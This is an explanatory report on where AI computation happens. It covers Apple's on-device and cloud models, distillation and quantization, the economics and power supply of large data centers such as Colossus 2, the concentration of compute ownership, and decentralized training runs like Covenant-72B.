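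Requests that leave the device go to Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed to delete each request after answering it. Apple originally built the system using only its own chips in its own data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the most demanding requests now go to Google's data centers. Apple still controls the software there, and its devices reject any server running software Apple has not approved.

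Google also contributed to the models themselves. Apple's head of AI, Amar Subramanya, said at the briefing that Apple had refined four of the five models, including both device models, "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes all five as distilled from Gemini, so accounts differ on the fifth, AFM 3 Cloud Pro. Apple says it uses none of the Gemini models that Google offers to customers.

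The new models were due to arrive with Apple's fall 2026 software. In October, MacRumors found signs in a test version of the Apple TV software that Apple may start asking users to share their Siri conversations to improve its models. Apple had said in June that it did not train on users' interactions. If Apple adds the option, it will have a way to collect data from devices for central training.

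### Learning from a larger model

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The simplest version trains the student to predict answers the teacher wrote. A more informative version also uses the probabilities the teacher assigns to words it did not choose.

Suppose a sentence begins "She poured the" and continues with "tea". Ordinary training rewards a model only for the probability it gave to "tea". With p for the teacher's probabilities and q for the student's, the two losses are

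ordinary loss = −log q(tea)

distillation loss = −[p(tea) log q(tea) + p(coffee) log q(coffee) + …]

The table compares two students, with the vocabulary reduced to three words.

| | Tea | Coffee | Gravel | Ordinary loss | Distillation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60% | 30% | 10% | | |
| Student A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Student B | 60% | 5% | 35% | 0.51 | 1.31 |

Ordinary training scores the students equally on this example, although student B gives a higher probability to people pouring gravel than to people pouring coffee. Distillation corrects student B immediately, while ordinary training would need other sentences in which people pour coffee.

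Apple used the second version for its 2025 phone model. It first trained the 3-billion-parameter model on about 14 trillion tokens. It then expanded a copy into a mixture-of-experts model, with 64 experts in every other layer, and trained that on another trillion tokens. Apple used this larger model as the teacher while repeating the last tenth of the small model's training. Building the teacher from the small model cut the cost of training the teacher by 90 percent.

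A phone can run the small model, but training it took far more computation than a phone could provide. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training on 14 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A phone that performs 10^12 FLOP/s would need 8,000 years to train the model.

### Fitting the model into memory

A phone has to fit the model into its memory, and the speed of that memory limits how fast the model can generate text, as Abstreiter, Tarkoma and Morabito explain in *Sometimes Painful but Certainly Promising* (2025). Storing each parameter in fewer bits therefore saves space and speeds up the answer.

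Quantization shrinks a model by storing each parameter less precisely. Developers usually train models with 16 bits per parameter, but Apple's 2025 on-device model uses only two for most of them. Two bits can represent four values, and Apple chose −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, multiplied by a scale that varies across the model. If the scale is 0.02, the available values are −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, so a parameter of 0.013 becomes 0.01.

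Such coarse rounding would badly damage most models if developers applied it only after training. Apple instead rounded the parameters during training, so that the model learned to work with the rounded values. Rounding makes gradients hard to calculate, because a tiny change to a parameter usually leaves its rounded value the same. Apple's engineers therefore calculated the gradients as if the rounding step were absent. They also added a small set of parameters, called adapters, to recover some of the lost quality.

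A larger model with low-precision parameters can do better than a smaller one with high-precision parameters. In *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI on personal machines, a 14-billion-parameter model with four bits per parameter answered 49.0 percent of a hard set of graduate-level questions correctly. A 4-billion-parameter model from the same family, with 16 bits per parameter, answered 48.5 percent correctly. The larger model takes up 7 gigabytes and the smaller one 8.

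The iPhone 16 Pro has 8 gigabytes of memory and reads 60 gigabytes per second. If each token requires reading the whole model once, the maximum speed is

tokens per second = bandwidth ÷ (parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8)

| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Size | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 16 | 6 GB | 10 tokens per second |
| 3 billion | 4 | 1.5 GB | 40 tokens per second |
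| 3 billion | 2 | 0.75 GB | 80 tokens per second |
| 14 billion | 4 | 7 GB | 9 tokens per second |
| 70 billion | 2 | 17.5 GB | Does not fit |

The operating system and other apps need memory too, so the 6- and 7-gigabyte models would be impractical on this phone. Real speeds are lower because the phone also reads the KV cache and slows down when it gets hot. Apple had the later layers of the model reuse the cache of the earlier ones, which made the cache 37.5 percent smaller.

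Phones are very energy-efficient at running AI models. In tests by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, an iPhone 16 Pro running a 4-billion-parameter model took 37 seconds per question and drew 9.5 watts, while a desktop Mac took 3.5 seconds and drew 240 watts. The phone used less than half as much energy per question but answered fewer correctly, 38 percent compared with 44.5 percent. It gave roughly as many correct answers per unit of energy as an Nvidia B200 data-center chip running a model twice the size for 64 users at once.

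### Keeping most of the model in storage

Phones have much more flash storage than memory, but flash is slower to read. In *Paging the Experts*, Shams (2026) ran a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters on an iPhone 17 Pro Max by keeping its experts in storage and loading them as needed. The model takes up about 20 gigabytes, but the program used less than 3 gigabytes of memory in the tests that recorded memory use.

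Every token can need different experts. The model has 40 layers and uses eight routed experts in each, so the program may have to load 320 experts, or about 570 megabytes, for a single token. In four longer tests, the phone took around five minutes to write 512 tokens, about two per second, and requested about 320 gigabytes of expert data.

AFM 3 Core Advanced also stores its 20 billion parameters in flash, but it avoids most of this traffic by choosing experts for a whole prompt rather than for each token. It combines them with a large shared part to form an ordinary model with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and occasionally changes the selection while generating the answer. If Apple compressed this model to two bits per parameter as well, the active part would occupy at most a gigabyte, small enough for fast answers. The disadvantage is that each answer uses only a fraction of what the model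 has learned.

### Cars that cannot wait for a network

Self-driving cars run their models on board even though a private computer is an expensive way to run AI. At 30 meters per second, a car travels three meters during a 100-millisecond exchange with a data center, and in a tunnel it might get no reply at all. Companies such as Tesla and Waymo therefore put a powerful computer in every car, which sits idle whenever the car is parked. They still train the driving models in data centers, using a selection of road recordings from the whole fleet, and send each car a copy of the new version.

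### How many questions a local model can answer

The most favorable evidence for local AI comes from *Intelligence per Watt*. Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave about a million questions to more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token. Half of the questions were real ChatGPT prompts, and most of the others were reasoning problems. An answer to a reasoning problem counted as a success if it was correct, and a chat answer did if another AI model judged it at least as good as the answer from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model.

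At least one of the local models succeeded on 88.7 percent of the questions. Reaching that rate in practice would require always knowing in advance which model will do best, and having more than 20 models to choose from gives many chances to succeed. Even with perfect selection, the figure may be too high, because the share of reasoning problems that at least one local model solved is 63 percent in an appendix table but 88 percent in the main results.

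The best single model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, succeeded on 71.3 percent, up from 23.2 percent for the best local model in 2023. The table compares gpt-oss-120b with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time of the study.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| Reasoning problems | 65.0% | 77.9% |
| Knowledge across many subjects | 78.3% | 87.4% |
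| Graduate-level questions | 55.3% | 66.5% |

The local model was as good as Gemini for everyday chat but 9 to 13 percentage points behind on the harder tests. It is also far too large for a phone. It has about 120 billion parameters in total and ran on a Mac with 128 gigabytes of memory.

The study also simulated a day of 80 million questions, sending those that small models could answer to Macs and the rest to a large model in a data center. With a router that chose correctly 80 percent of the time, this split used 64 percent less energy and cost 59 percent less than sending everything to the large model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the savings mainly to the smaller models. A data center could run the same models in batches, so the result supports using small models more than it supports running them on Macs.

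### How far consumer hardware lags

A graphics card in a gaming PC can run larger models than a phone. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) found that the best open-weight models that fit on such a card were a year or less behind the frontier. The estimate used several measures, including science questions and people's preferences between chatbots.

A newer estimate covers all open-weight models, including those that need a server. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put them about four months behind the best closed models in early 2026, slightly further than in October 2025. Models small enough for a gaming PC are presumably further behind, and those that fit on a phone further still. The lag also depends on developers continuing to publish their models' parameters.

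Epoch AI found that the price per token for the same performance also fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though the rate varied widely between tasks. Cheaper AI does not necessarily move to devices. A better training method may fit last year's ability into a model small enough for a phone, but a server can also run that smaller model more cheaply. The Mac owners who rent out spare capacity through Darkbloom saw their earnings fall for this reason.

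### Long tasks

A model that matches the best models on single questions may still be much worse at long tasks. An AI agent may have to take hundreds of steps, such as opening files, running programs and correcting mistakes. If a task has 100 steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes only 37 percent of its tasks. At 99.9 percent per step, it finishes 90 percent. Real agents can detect and fix some errors, but small differences in reliability still compound over many steps.

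Phones are also slow at long tasks. An agent that writes a million tokens at 40 tokens per second would need almost seven hours. At 10 watts, it would use about 70 watt-hours, or roughly five full charges of a typical phone battery. A phone could do this overnight while plugged in, but that is too slow for a user who is waiting for the answer.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran a small test of agents on 80 command-line tasks. The open-weight model MiniMax-M2.5 completed 37.5 percent of them on a Mac and 39.7 percent on a server with eight H100s. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 28.2 and 30.4 percent. With either model, the Mac took more than 10 times as long and used nearly three times as much energy. The test shows that a powerful personal computer can run agents with little loss of accuracy. But it included only open-weight models, so it doesn't measure how far local agents are behind the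 best ones in data centers.

The difference appears to matter, since Apple reserves complex reasoning and tool-using agents for AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the model that needs Nvidia's chips.

### Will AI follow computing from mainframes to PCs?

Saad-Falcon and colleagues argue that AI could repeat the move from mainframes, large computers shared by many users, to personal computers. From 1946 to 2009, computation per unit of energy doubled about every 18 months. Work moved to PCs when they could do what their users needed on the power available at a desk, even if mainframes were still faster.

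Local AI has been improving in a similar way. In the study, accuracy per watt for the best combination of model and hardware rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7. The memory available in consumer machines also grew 126-fold between 2012 and 2025.

The argument works best for tasks where quality can improve only so far. When Apple's evaluators compared AFM 3 Core Advanced with the company's previous dictation system, they preferred the new model 44.7 percent of the time and the old one 17.6 percent. Once a phone transcribes speech almost perfectly, a larger model can improve the result very little. The same may become true of message summaries and simple translations.

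A shortage of data-center capacity could also push work onto devices. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the number the world's chips could serve was growing three- to fourfold. If prices rise as a result, people will have more reason to use the chips they already own.

Critics of the analogy can reply that frontier models keep improving. Although a one-year lag matters little to someone who wants help with a letter, it matters a great deal to a programmer whose competitors use the latest agents. People also ask for more as models improve, so testing local models on old ChatGPT prompts probably overstates how well they meet current needs.

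Apple's evaluations suggest that its server models are improving faster than its phone models. Evaluators preferred AFM 3 Core to the previous phone model on 45.6 percent of prompts, and the older model on 23.3 percent. They preferred the main server model to its predecessor on 64.7 percent of prompts, and the predecessor on 8.7 percent. Apple compared each model only with its predecessor, so these figures do not measure the gap between phone and server, but they give no sign that it is closing.

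The analogy is also weak because a phone cannot train the model it runs, whereas a PC owner could write a new program on the PC without a mainframe. All of Apple's 2026 models, including those for phones, started from a common foundation that the company trained on AI chips in data centers. Devices receive copies of these models, and a substantially better model requires another central training run.

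Those copies would keep working if the data centers closed, which gives some support to the premise that no single site holds AI capability, but they would stop improving. Selling another billion iPhones would give more people access to the same 3-billion-parameter model without making it more capable.

### Data centers and the price of phone memory

The mainframe analogy also depends on personal devices continuing to get more memory for the money. In 2026 they got less, largely because of AI data centers. GlobalData (2026) explains that the companies building them buy memory in huge quantities, pay premium prices and sign multi-year contracts. Memory makers have shifted production toward these customers, leaving less for phones.

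IDC (2026), a market research firm, reported in August that the cost of memory and storage chips had risen more than 300 percent in a year. It expected the average smartphone to cost $581 in 2026, up 27.6 percent. Marketplace's *AI infrastructure is making smartphones pricier* (2026) cites a lower estimate from Counterpoint Research of a 15 percent average increase worldwide. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, called the rise in costs "unsustainable" in an interview quoted in *Apple Prepares to Raise Prices Due to Memory Chip Crunch* (Brome, 2026).

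Memory alone could account for much of the increase in the price of premium phones. AppleInsider's *DRAM pricing will mean more iPhone price hikes in 2027* (2026) reports that Apple was paying $1.50 per gigabit in September and had agreed to pay $2 in the new year. A phone with 12 gigabytes has 96 gigabits, so its memory would cost $144 at the September price and $192 at the new one. If Apple's costs rose as fast as IDC's figure, the same memory cost no more than $36 a year earlier. The increase of at least $108 by September is close to the roughly $100 that Apple, Google and Samsung added to the price of their premium phones.

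Cheap phones are affected more because their makers have less profit to absorb the cost. Sales of phones under $100 fell by almost 60 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to IDC. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes the firm's December forecast, in which the average phone price rises another 16.5 percent in 2027, to $682. IDC expects phone makers to ship 953 million units that year, the fewest since 2012.

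Some manufacturers are also putting less memory in their phones, which limits the models they can run. GlobalData reports that Google raised the price of its Pixel 11 phones and cut the memory in the basic Pro versions from 16 gigabytes to 12. At four bits per parameter, the four gigabytes removed could have held a model with 8 billion parameters.

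## Colossus 2: the cost, power and ownership of the largest data centers

Colossus 2, an AI data center in Memphis, Tennessee, had the computing power of about 1.1 million H100 chips in November 2026, more than any other site. It belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI division of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. In May SpaceX was training its model Grok 5 there, according to its prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). The AI company Anthropic and the programming start-up Cursor also use the site.

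Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the cost of the site at $35.8 billion and its IT power, the electricity its computing hardware can draw, at 946 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI bases its estimates on satellite images, cooling equipment and company filings. About 80 percent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, so the real figure for Colossus 2 could easily be anywhere from 680 to 1,320 megawatts.

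In October 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, overtook Colossus 2 in electrical power. New Carlisle still has less computing power because its chips do less arithmetic per watt. The table adds figures from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* and *Huawei Horinger*.

| Site | Chip owner | H100-equivalents | IT power | Cost | Cost per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
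| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion | $37.8 million |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | $31.2 billion | $37.9 million |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | $39.3 billion | $37.9 million |
| Aiken | Meta | 147,000 | 129 MW | $4.9 billion | $38.0 million |
| Horinger, China | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW | $6.4 billion | $37.6 million |

SpaceXAI built Colossus 2 quickly. It began clearing land beside an existing building in February 2025 and had about 110,000 Nvidia processors running by October. The site reached 946 megawatts in June 2026, less than 16 months after work began. Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that one of the newer buildings took about five months, and they expect another to take four.

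### Savings that level off

Every site in the table has an estimated cost of about $38 million per megawatt, from Meta's at 129 megawatts to Amazon's at 1,037, probably because Epoch AI estimates cost largely from power. Readers therefore cannot use these figures to tell whether large sites are cheaper per megawatt.

Some savings must shrink as a site grows. Design, permits and other fixed costs depend little on size, so

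cost per megawatt = c + F ÷ size in megawatts

Here F is the total fixed cost and c is the cost of each additional megawatt. If F were $500 million, it would add $5 million per megawatt at a 100-megawatt site, $0.5 million at 1,000 megawatts and $0.25 million at 2,000. Doubling a site from 1,000 to 2,000 megawatts would therefore save less than 1 percent of the total cost per megawatt.

A builder's methods can affect cost more than the size of the site does. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that a draft prospectus put the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. SpaceX removed the figure from the later version. The figure cannot include the chips, which cost at least $15 million per megawatt at the prices Epoch AI uses, and it is unclear whether it includes the power plant.

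Cooling and power losses add to the electricity a site needs. Engineers measure this overhead by dividing the power used by the whole facility by the power used by its IT equipment. Where Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes a peak ratio of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the companies that own many very large data centers, and 1.4 for other owners. Colossus 2 would need about 1,320 megawatts in total at 1.4, and 1,140 at 1.2, which is 14 percent less. The ratio cannot fall below 1, which limits further reductions. A phone needs no chillers, so efficient cooling gives a large data center an advantage over a small one but not over a phone.

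Owners also need to keep expensive hardware in use, because it loses value even when idle. At Colossus 2, the loss is about $20 million a day if the equipment lasts five years. SpaceX rents part of the site to Anthropic, along with all of its older neighbor Colossus 1, for $1.25 billion a month. The agreement runs until May 2029, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice. Renting out spare capacity can at most bring a site close to full use. On the day for which DeepSeek published figures, its average number of servers in use was already 82 percent of the peak.

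### Advantages that keep growing

Chips that train one model have to exchange results after every batch, so a fast network inside the site lets more of them work together. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a type of Nvidia rack whose 72 chips can send a total of 28.8 terabits per second to other racks, as much as 144,000 home connections of 200 megabits per second.

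If SpaceXAI devoted all of Colossus 2 to one model for 100 days and achieved 30 percent of its peak 8-bit speed, it could do about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. This is 150 times the computation Meta used for Llama 3 405B. Epoch AI expects data movement to start leaving chips of the H100's generation underused at 2 × 10^28 FLOP, more than three times as much as this run, so larger sites should still allow larger training runs. In practice, owners often divide a site among several jobs and customers.

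Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It projects that Colossus 2 will reach 1,531 megawatts in early 2027, and that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

The largest buyers also have better access to scarce chips and memory. Their discounts do not seem to be public, but a secure supply may be worth more than a discount. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the rental price of an AI chip had risen about 30 percent by May 2026. Companies that had already bought chips or signed long contracts avoided the increase. Phone makers had no such protection when data-center companies bought up memory.

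Few organizations could raise $35.8 billion for one site. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a version of its prospectus, reports a net loss of $4.9 billion for 2025. The company made $20.7 billion in capital investments that year, more than half of it in AI, according to The Decoder. SpaceX still raised $75 billion when it first sold shares to the public in 2026.

This advantage also has a limit. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. The companies spending the most already put most of their operating profits into it. Epoch AI argues that spending could grow much faster only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

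Purchasing terms and access to capital depend on a company's size rather than the size of any one site. A company that orders a million chips gets the same terms whether it installs them at one site or twenty.

### Who owns the computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google owned the most, about a quarter of the world total.

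The estimate covers data-center chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. It leaves out the processors in phones, home computers and cars. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says the estimate also excludes chips smuggled into China and manufacturers' unsold stock. Some of the chips it assigns to a technology company belong partly to outside investors.

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. The world's smartphones might add the equivalent of 5 million more, which would reduce the five companies' share to 57 percent. But only about 375,000 of those 5 million are usable in practice, and counting only those would make the share 70 percent.

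The companies that own AI computing power are also not always the ones that use it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use, and the owners use much of their own capacity for other purposes, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together used 20 to 30 percent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. It attributes roughly another 15 percent to the AI labs inside Google and Meta. The five best-equipped frontier developers therefore probably used less than half of the total.

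Their share may grow. Epoch AI gives an example in which two developers together start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and increase theirs fourfold each year, while the world total triples each year. They would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five.

These figures partly support the premise that no single site or owner holds AI capability. Colossus 2 has less than 6 percent of the computing power that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, and an even smaller share of what they have sold since. Closing it would interrupt SpaceXAI's training but remove little of the world's capacity. No company owns a majority of that capacity, but the five largest owners could together switch off most of it.

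### Limits on a single site

Electricity is the most immediate obstacle to building a very large site. In the United States, requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI. SpaceXAI had the first part of Colossus 2 running in under eight months because it generated its own power, using temporary gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that regulators had counted 69 turbines by July 2026, with a total capacity of about 1,775 megawatts.

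The potential revenue explains the hurry. Gaffney cites an estimate from the research firm Cleanview that an AI data center can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, Colossus 2 could bring in $9.5 billion to $11.4 billion a year before running costs. Waiting another 47 months for the grid could have cost at least $37 billion in revenue, more than the site itself cost. The calculation assumes full capacity and steady prices, so it probably overstates the loss.

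In 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power, and it regarded off-grid power as a stopgap. Plans soon changed, and Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that developers of the largest proposed campuses intended to build and run their own power supply.

SpaceX still wants grid power for Colossus 2. On November 29, 2026, Musk wrote that a new high-voltage link would give the site almost another gigawatt. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) noted that the utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, had not given a figure or a date, and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 megawatts. Two days later, Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the site had connected.

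Sites several times larger would be harder to supply with power. The highest-capacity power lines in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Utilities also hesitate to build lines and power stations for one very large customer, because they could lose their investment if demand for AI fell or the customer went bankrupt.

Neighbors object to the noise and pollution. Mississippi had let SpaceXAI run its portable turbines for up to a year without air permits, and in April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued, calling the turbines an unpermitted power plant. The US Justice Department sided with the company, arguing that a shutdown would threaten national security.

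On November 3, 2026, local ballots in 10 states included 41 measures on data centers. Voters chose restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Opponents worried about electricity, water, land and noise. Five places in Ohio banned all new data centers, and four others banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts.

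A data center at the 25-megawatt limit could still hold about 21,000 H100-equivalents, more than Meta used to train Llama 3 405B, assuming the chips used at Colossus 2 and an overhead of 1.4. The votes also apply only in the places that held them. The week before the election, Musk had announced two more data centers for the Southaven site (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

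US restrictions on selling its most advanced AI chips to China limit the size of sites there. Huawei's Horinger site has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 and needs about two and a half times as much electricity for the same computing power. Memory is an even tighter constraint. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and expects the gap to narrow to a factor of 11 by 2028.

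The Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping the rules, estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. It says such a shipment could let China build some of the world's largest AI data centers. The rules have not led Huawei to spread its computing over small devices. Epoch AI expects Horinger to double in power by early 2028.

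### Linking several sites with dedicated fiber

A company that cannot get enough power in one place can train a model across several sites connected by its own optical fiber. Epoch AI worked out how a company might do this with 10 gigawatts, about ten times the power of Colossus 2. Its example places 23 data centers in the eastern United States next to gas power plants that each have 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. About 4,800 kilometers of fiber connect the sites in a ring.

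Together, the sites would have 3.7 million Nvidia chips. In about 100 days, they could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, enough to train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens. The sites would share the work by data parallelism, as Meta's 128 copies of Llama 3 405B did. Traffic that needs faster links would stay inside each site.

Epoch AI assumes batches of 1.1 billion tokens, so the training run takes about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each. To add no more than 5 percent to the training time, each exchange has to finish in about a quarter of a second:

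- Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometers of fiber.
- At two bytes per parameter, the gradient is 144 terabytes. A link of 6 petabits (6 × 10^15 bits) per second sends that in 192 milliseconds.
- With small delays in the equipment, the total comes to about 220 milliseconds.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large cable under the Atlantic, and equals 30 million home connections of 200 megabits per second. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for laying the fiber and $120 million for the switches. The data centers would cost $90 billion to build, and the racks of chips another $150 billion. Even at ten times the estimate, the network would add less than 2 percent to the combined cost of the data centers and chips.

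The batch size is a more serious uncertainty, because Epoch AI extrapolated it from experiments on much smaller datasets. If the useful batch were a quarter as large, each step would take 1.2 seconds, and the same exchange could add 18 percent to the training time. Links with more bandwidth would shorten the exchange, but not below the 24 milliseconds that light takes to cover the distance.

Developers have already tried training models across shorter distances. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-center buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft plans to connect its large AI data centers in different regions to train models across them.

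Using existing power stations could also avoid some of the delays of a single giant site. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centers if those centers reduced their power use for 22 hours a year. But a company would need permits in many places, and each long link would be another possible point of failure. Future training methods might also require more communication than the links could carry. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can, and to link distant ones mainly for projects of more than 10 gigawatts.

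This way of dispersing computation has little in common with moving it to the edge.

| | Epoch AI's linked sites | Home computers |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each location | At least 110,000 AI chips | Usually one or two processors |
| Connection | 6 petabits per second | About 200 megabits per second |
| Owner | One company | Each household |
| Who can stop the whole system | The company | No single household |

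The 23 linked sites would withstand the loss of any one fairly well, since each has on average only about 4 percent of the chips. But they would all still depend on one company's money, chip orders and decisions. That company could get around a local ban or a weak grid without giving up control of the model.

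## Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B: training over the internet

Two projects reported in 2026 that they had trained language models on computers that belonged to many different people and exchanged data over the public internet. Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters, and Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion. They are the best evidence so far on whether large-scale training needs data centers or just works better there. Both runs succeeded, but even the larger one used only about a thousandth of the computation used to train xAI's Grok 4, and neither could have used phones.

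According to the arithmetic for Llama 3 405B, a pool of home computers that exchanged complete gradients after every batch could train no faster than one and a half of Meta's H100 chips. The developers of Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B got around this limit by changing how often the machines exchange results and how much they send each time.

### Exchanging results less often

DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, applies Gboard's federated averaging to large language models. Each participant trains a full copy of the model for many inner steps, one batch each, and then shares the total change in each parameter. In the outer step, the participants apply the average of these changes to the shared model.

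Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's developers used up to 500 inner steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts communication 500-fold. The loss grows with the number of participants. Going from one participant to eight had the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computation as a data center to produce an equally good model. This is a rough extrapolation from small groups, but it shows why adding machines brings a less than proportional gain.

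The start-up Prime Intellect used DiLoCo in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 14 machines with eight H100s each. The machines computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then needed 8.3 minutes to exchange results, so they spent 18 percent of the time waiting. With a model seven times as large, each exchange would have taken about seven times as long.

### Sending only the largest changes

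Covenant-72B reduced the size of each exchange with SparseLoCo, a method that sends only the largest changes, at low precision, and saves the rest for later. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe what each participant, or peer, does in a round. It starts with the shared parameters θ, takes 30 inner steps to reach θ′, and then calculates

change = θ − θ′

message = Q(Top-k(β × leftover + change))

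new leftover = β × leftover + change − message

Top-k keeps the k largest values and discards the others. Q rounds each of these values to two bits, which allows only four possibilities. The leftover contains everything that the peer has not yet sent, including the rounding errors. The factor β, which was 0.95, makes old leftovers fade slowly. When the peers have one another's messages, they all compute

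new θ = θ − α × average message

The factor α controls the size of the outer step. It was 1 for most of the run. When progress stalled late in training, the developers lowered it to 0.65, which helped.

The table shows one peer over two rounds, with only four parameters. It leaves out the rounding, and the peer sends only the largest value.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: change | **0.8** | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
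| Leftover after sending A | 0 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Round 2: 95% of the leftover | 0 | 0.475 | −0.095 | 0.19 |
| Round 2: new change | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.3 | **0.875** | 0.005 | 0.29 |
| Leftover after sending B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.29 |

The peer sends the first change to B a round late, together with the second. The two changes to C almost cancel out, so the peer saves bandwidth by not sending either.

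In the real run, each block of 4,096 parameters produced 64 values. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to give its position in the block. That makes 896 bits per block, about 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send every change at full 32-bit precision. For the whole model, a message shrinks from 288 gigabytes to about 2.

### The Covenant-72B run

The peers trained Covenant-72B on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Each round had 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5 percent of the time. If there were no gaps between rounds, the run took about 80 days.

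The connection speed this requires is unclear. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At those speeds, uploading a 2-gigabyte message would take more than two minutes, and downloading the messages from 16 other peers would take more than eight. Downloading all 16 in 70 seconds would take about 3.6 gigabits per second. Either the connections were several times faster than the stated limits, or much of the transfer happened outside those 70 seconds.

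On a 200-megabit home connection, the downloads would take about 21 minutes, slightly longer than the computing. SparseLoCo therefore raises the speed limit for a pool on such connections to about 6.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, if the peers keep computing while they download. That equals roughly 160 of Meta's H100s and is a hundred times the limit when peers exchange full gradients after every batch.

Recruiting more peers would not raise this limit, because each new peer adds another 2 gigabytes to everyone else's downloads. With about 146 peers, each would download as much as in an ordinary all-reduce with uncompressed two-byte numbers. The developers could relax the limit by using more inner steps, compressing the messages further, or having a server combine them first, but each change would need testing at scale.

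An average of 16.9 peers contributed to each round, and the developers capped the number at 20. At least 70 different peers took part over the whole run. The developers had planned to reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of the inner steps, on a fixed schedule. When fewer peers than expected joined, they held it constant for 13,500 inner steps so that the model could still train on the planned number of tokens.

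Anyone with suitable hardware could join without permission, so the project needed a defense against faulty or dishonest work. A program called a validator measures how much each peer's update improves the model's predictions on small samples of text. Each peer is assigned its own text, and an honest update should help more on that text than on text chosen at random. A peer that copied someone else's work would probably fail this test. The validator selects the best updates for each round, and peers earn rewards through a blockchain called Bittensor. The software scales the updates to a similar size before averaging them, so that no single peer can dominate the result.

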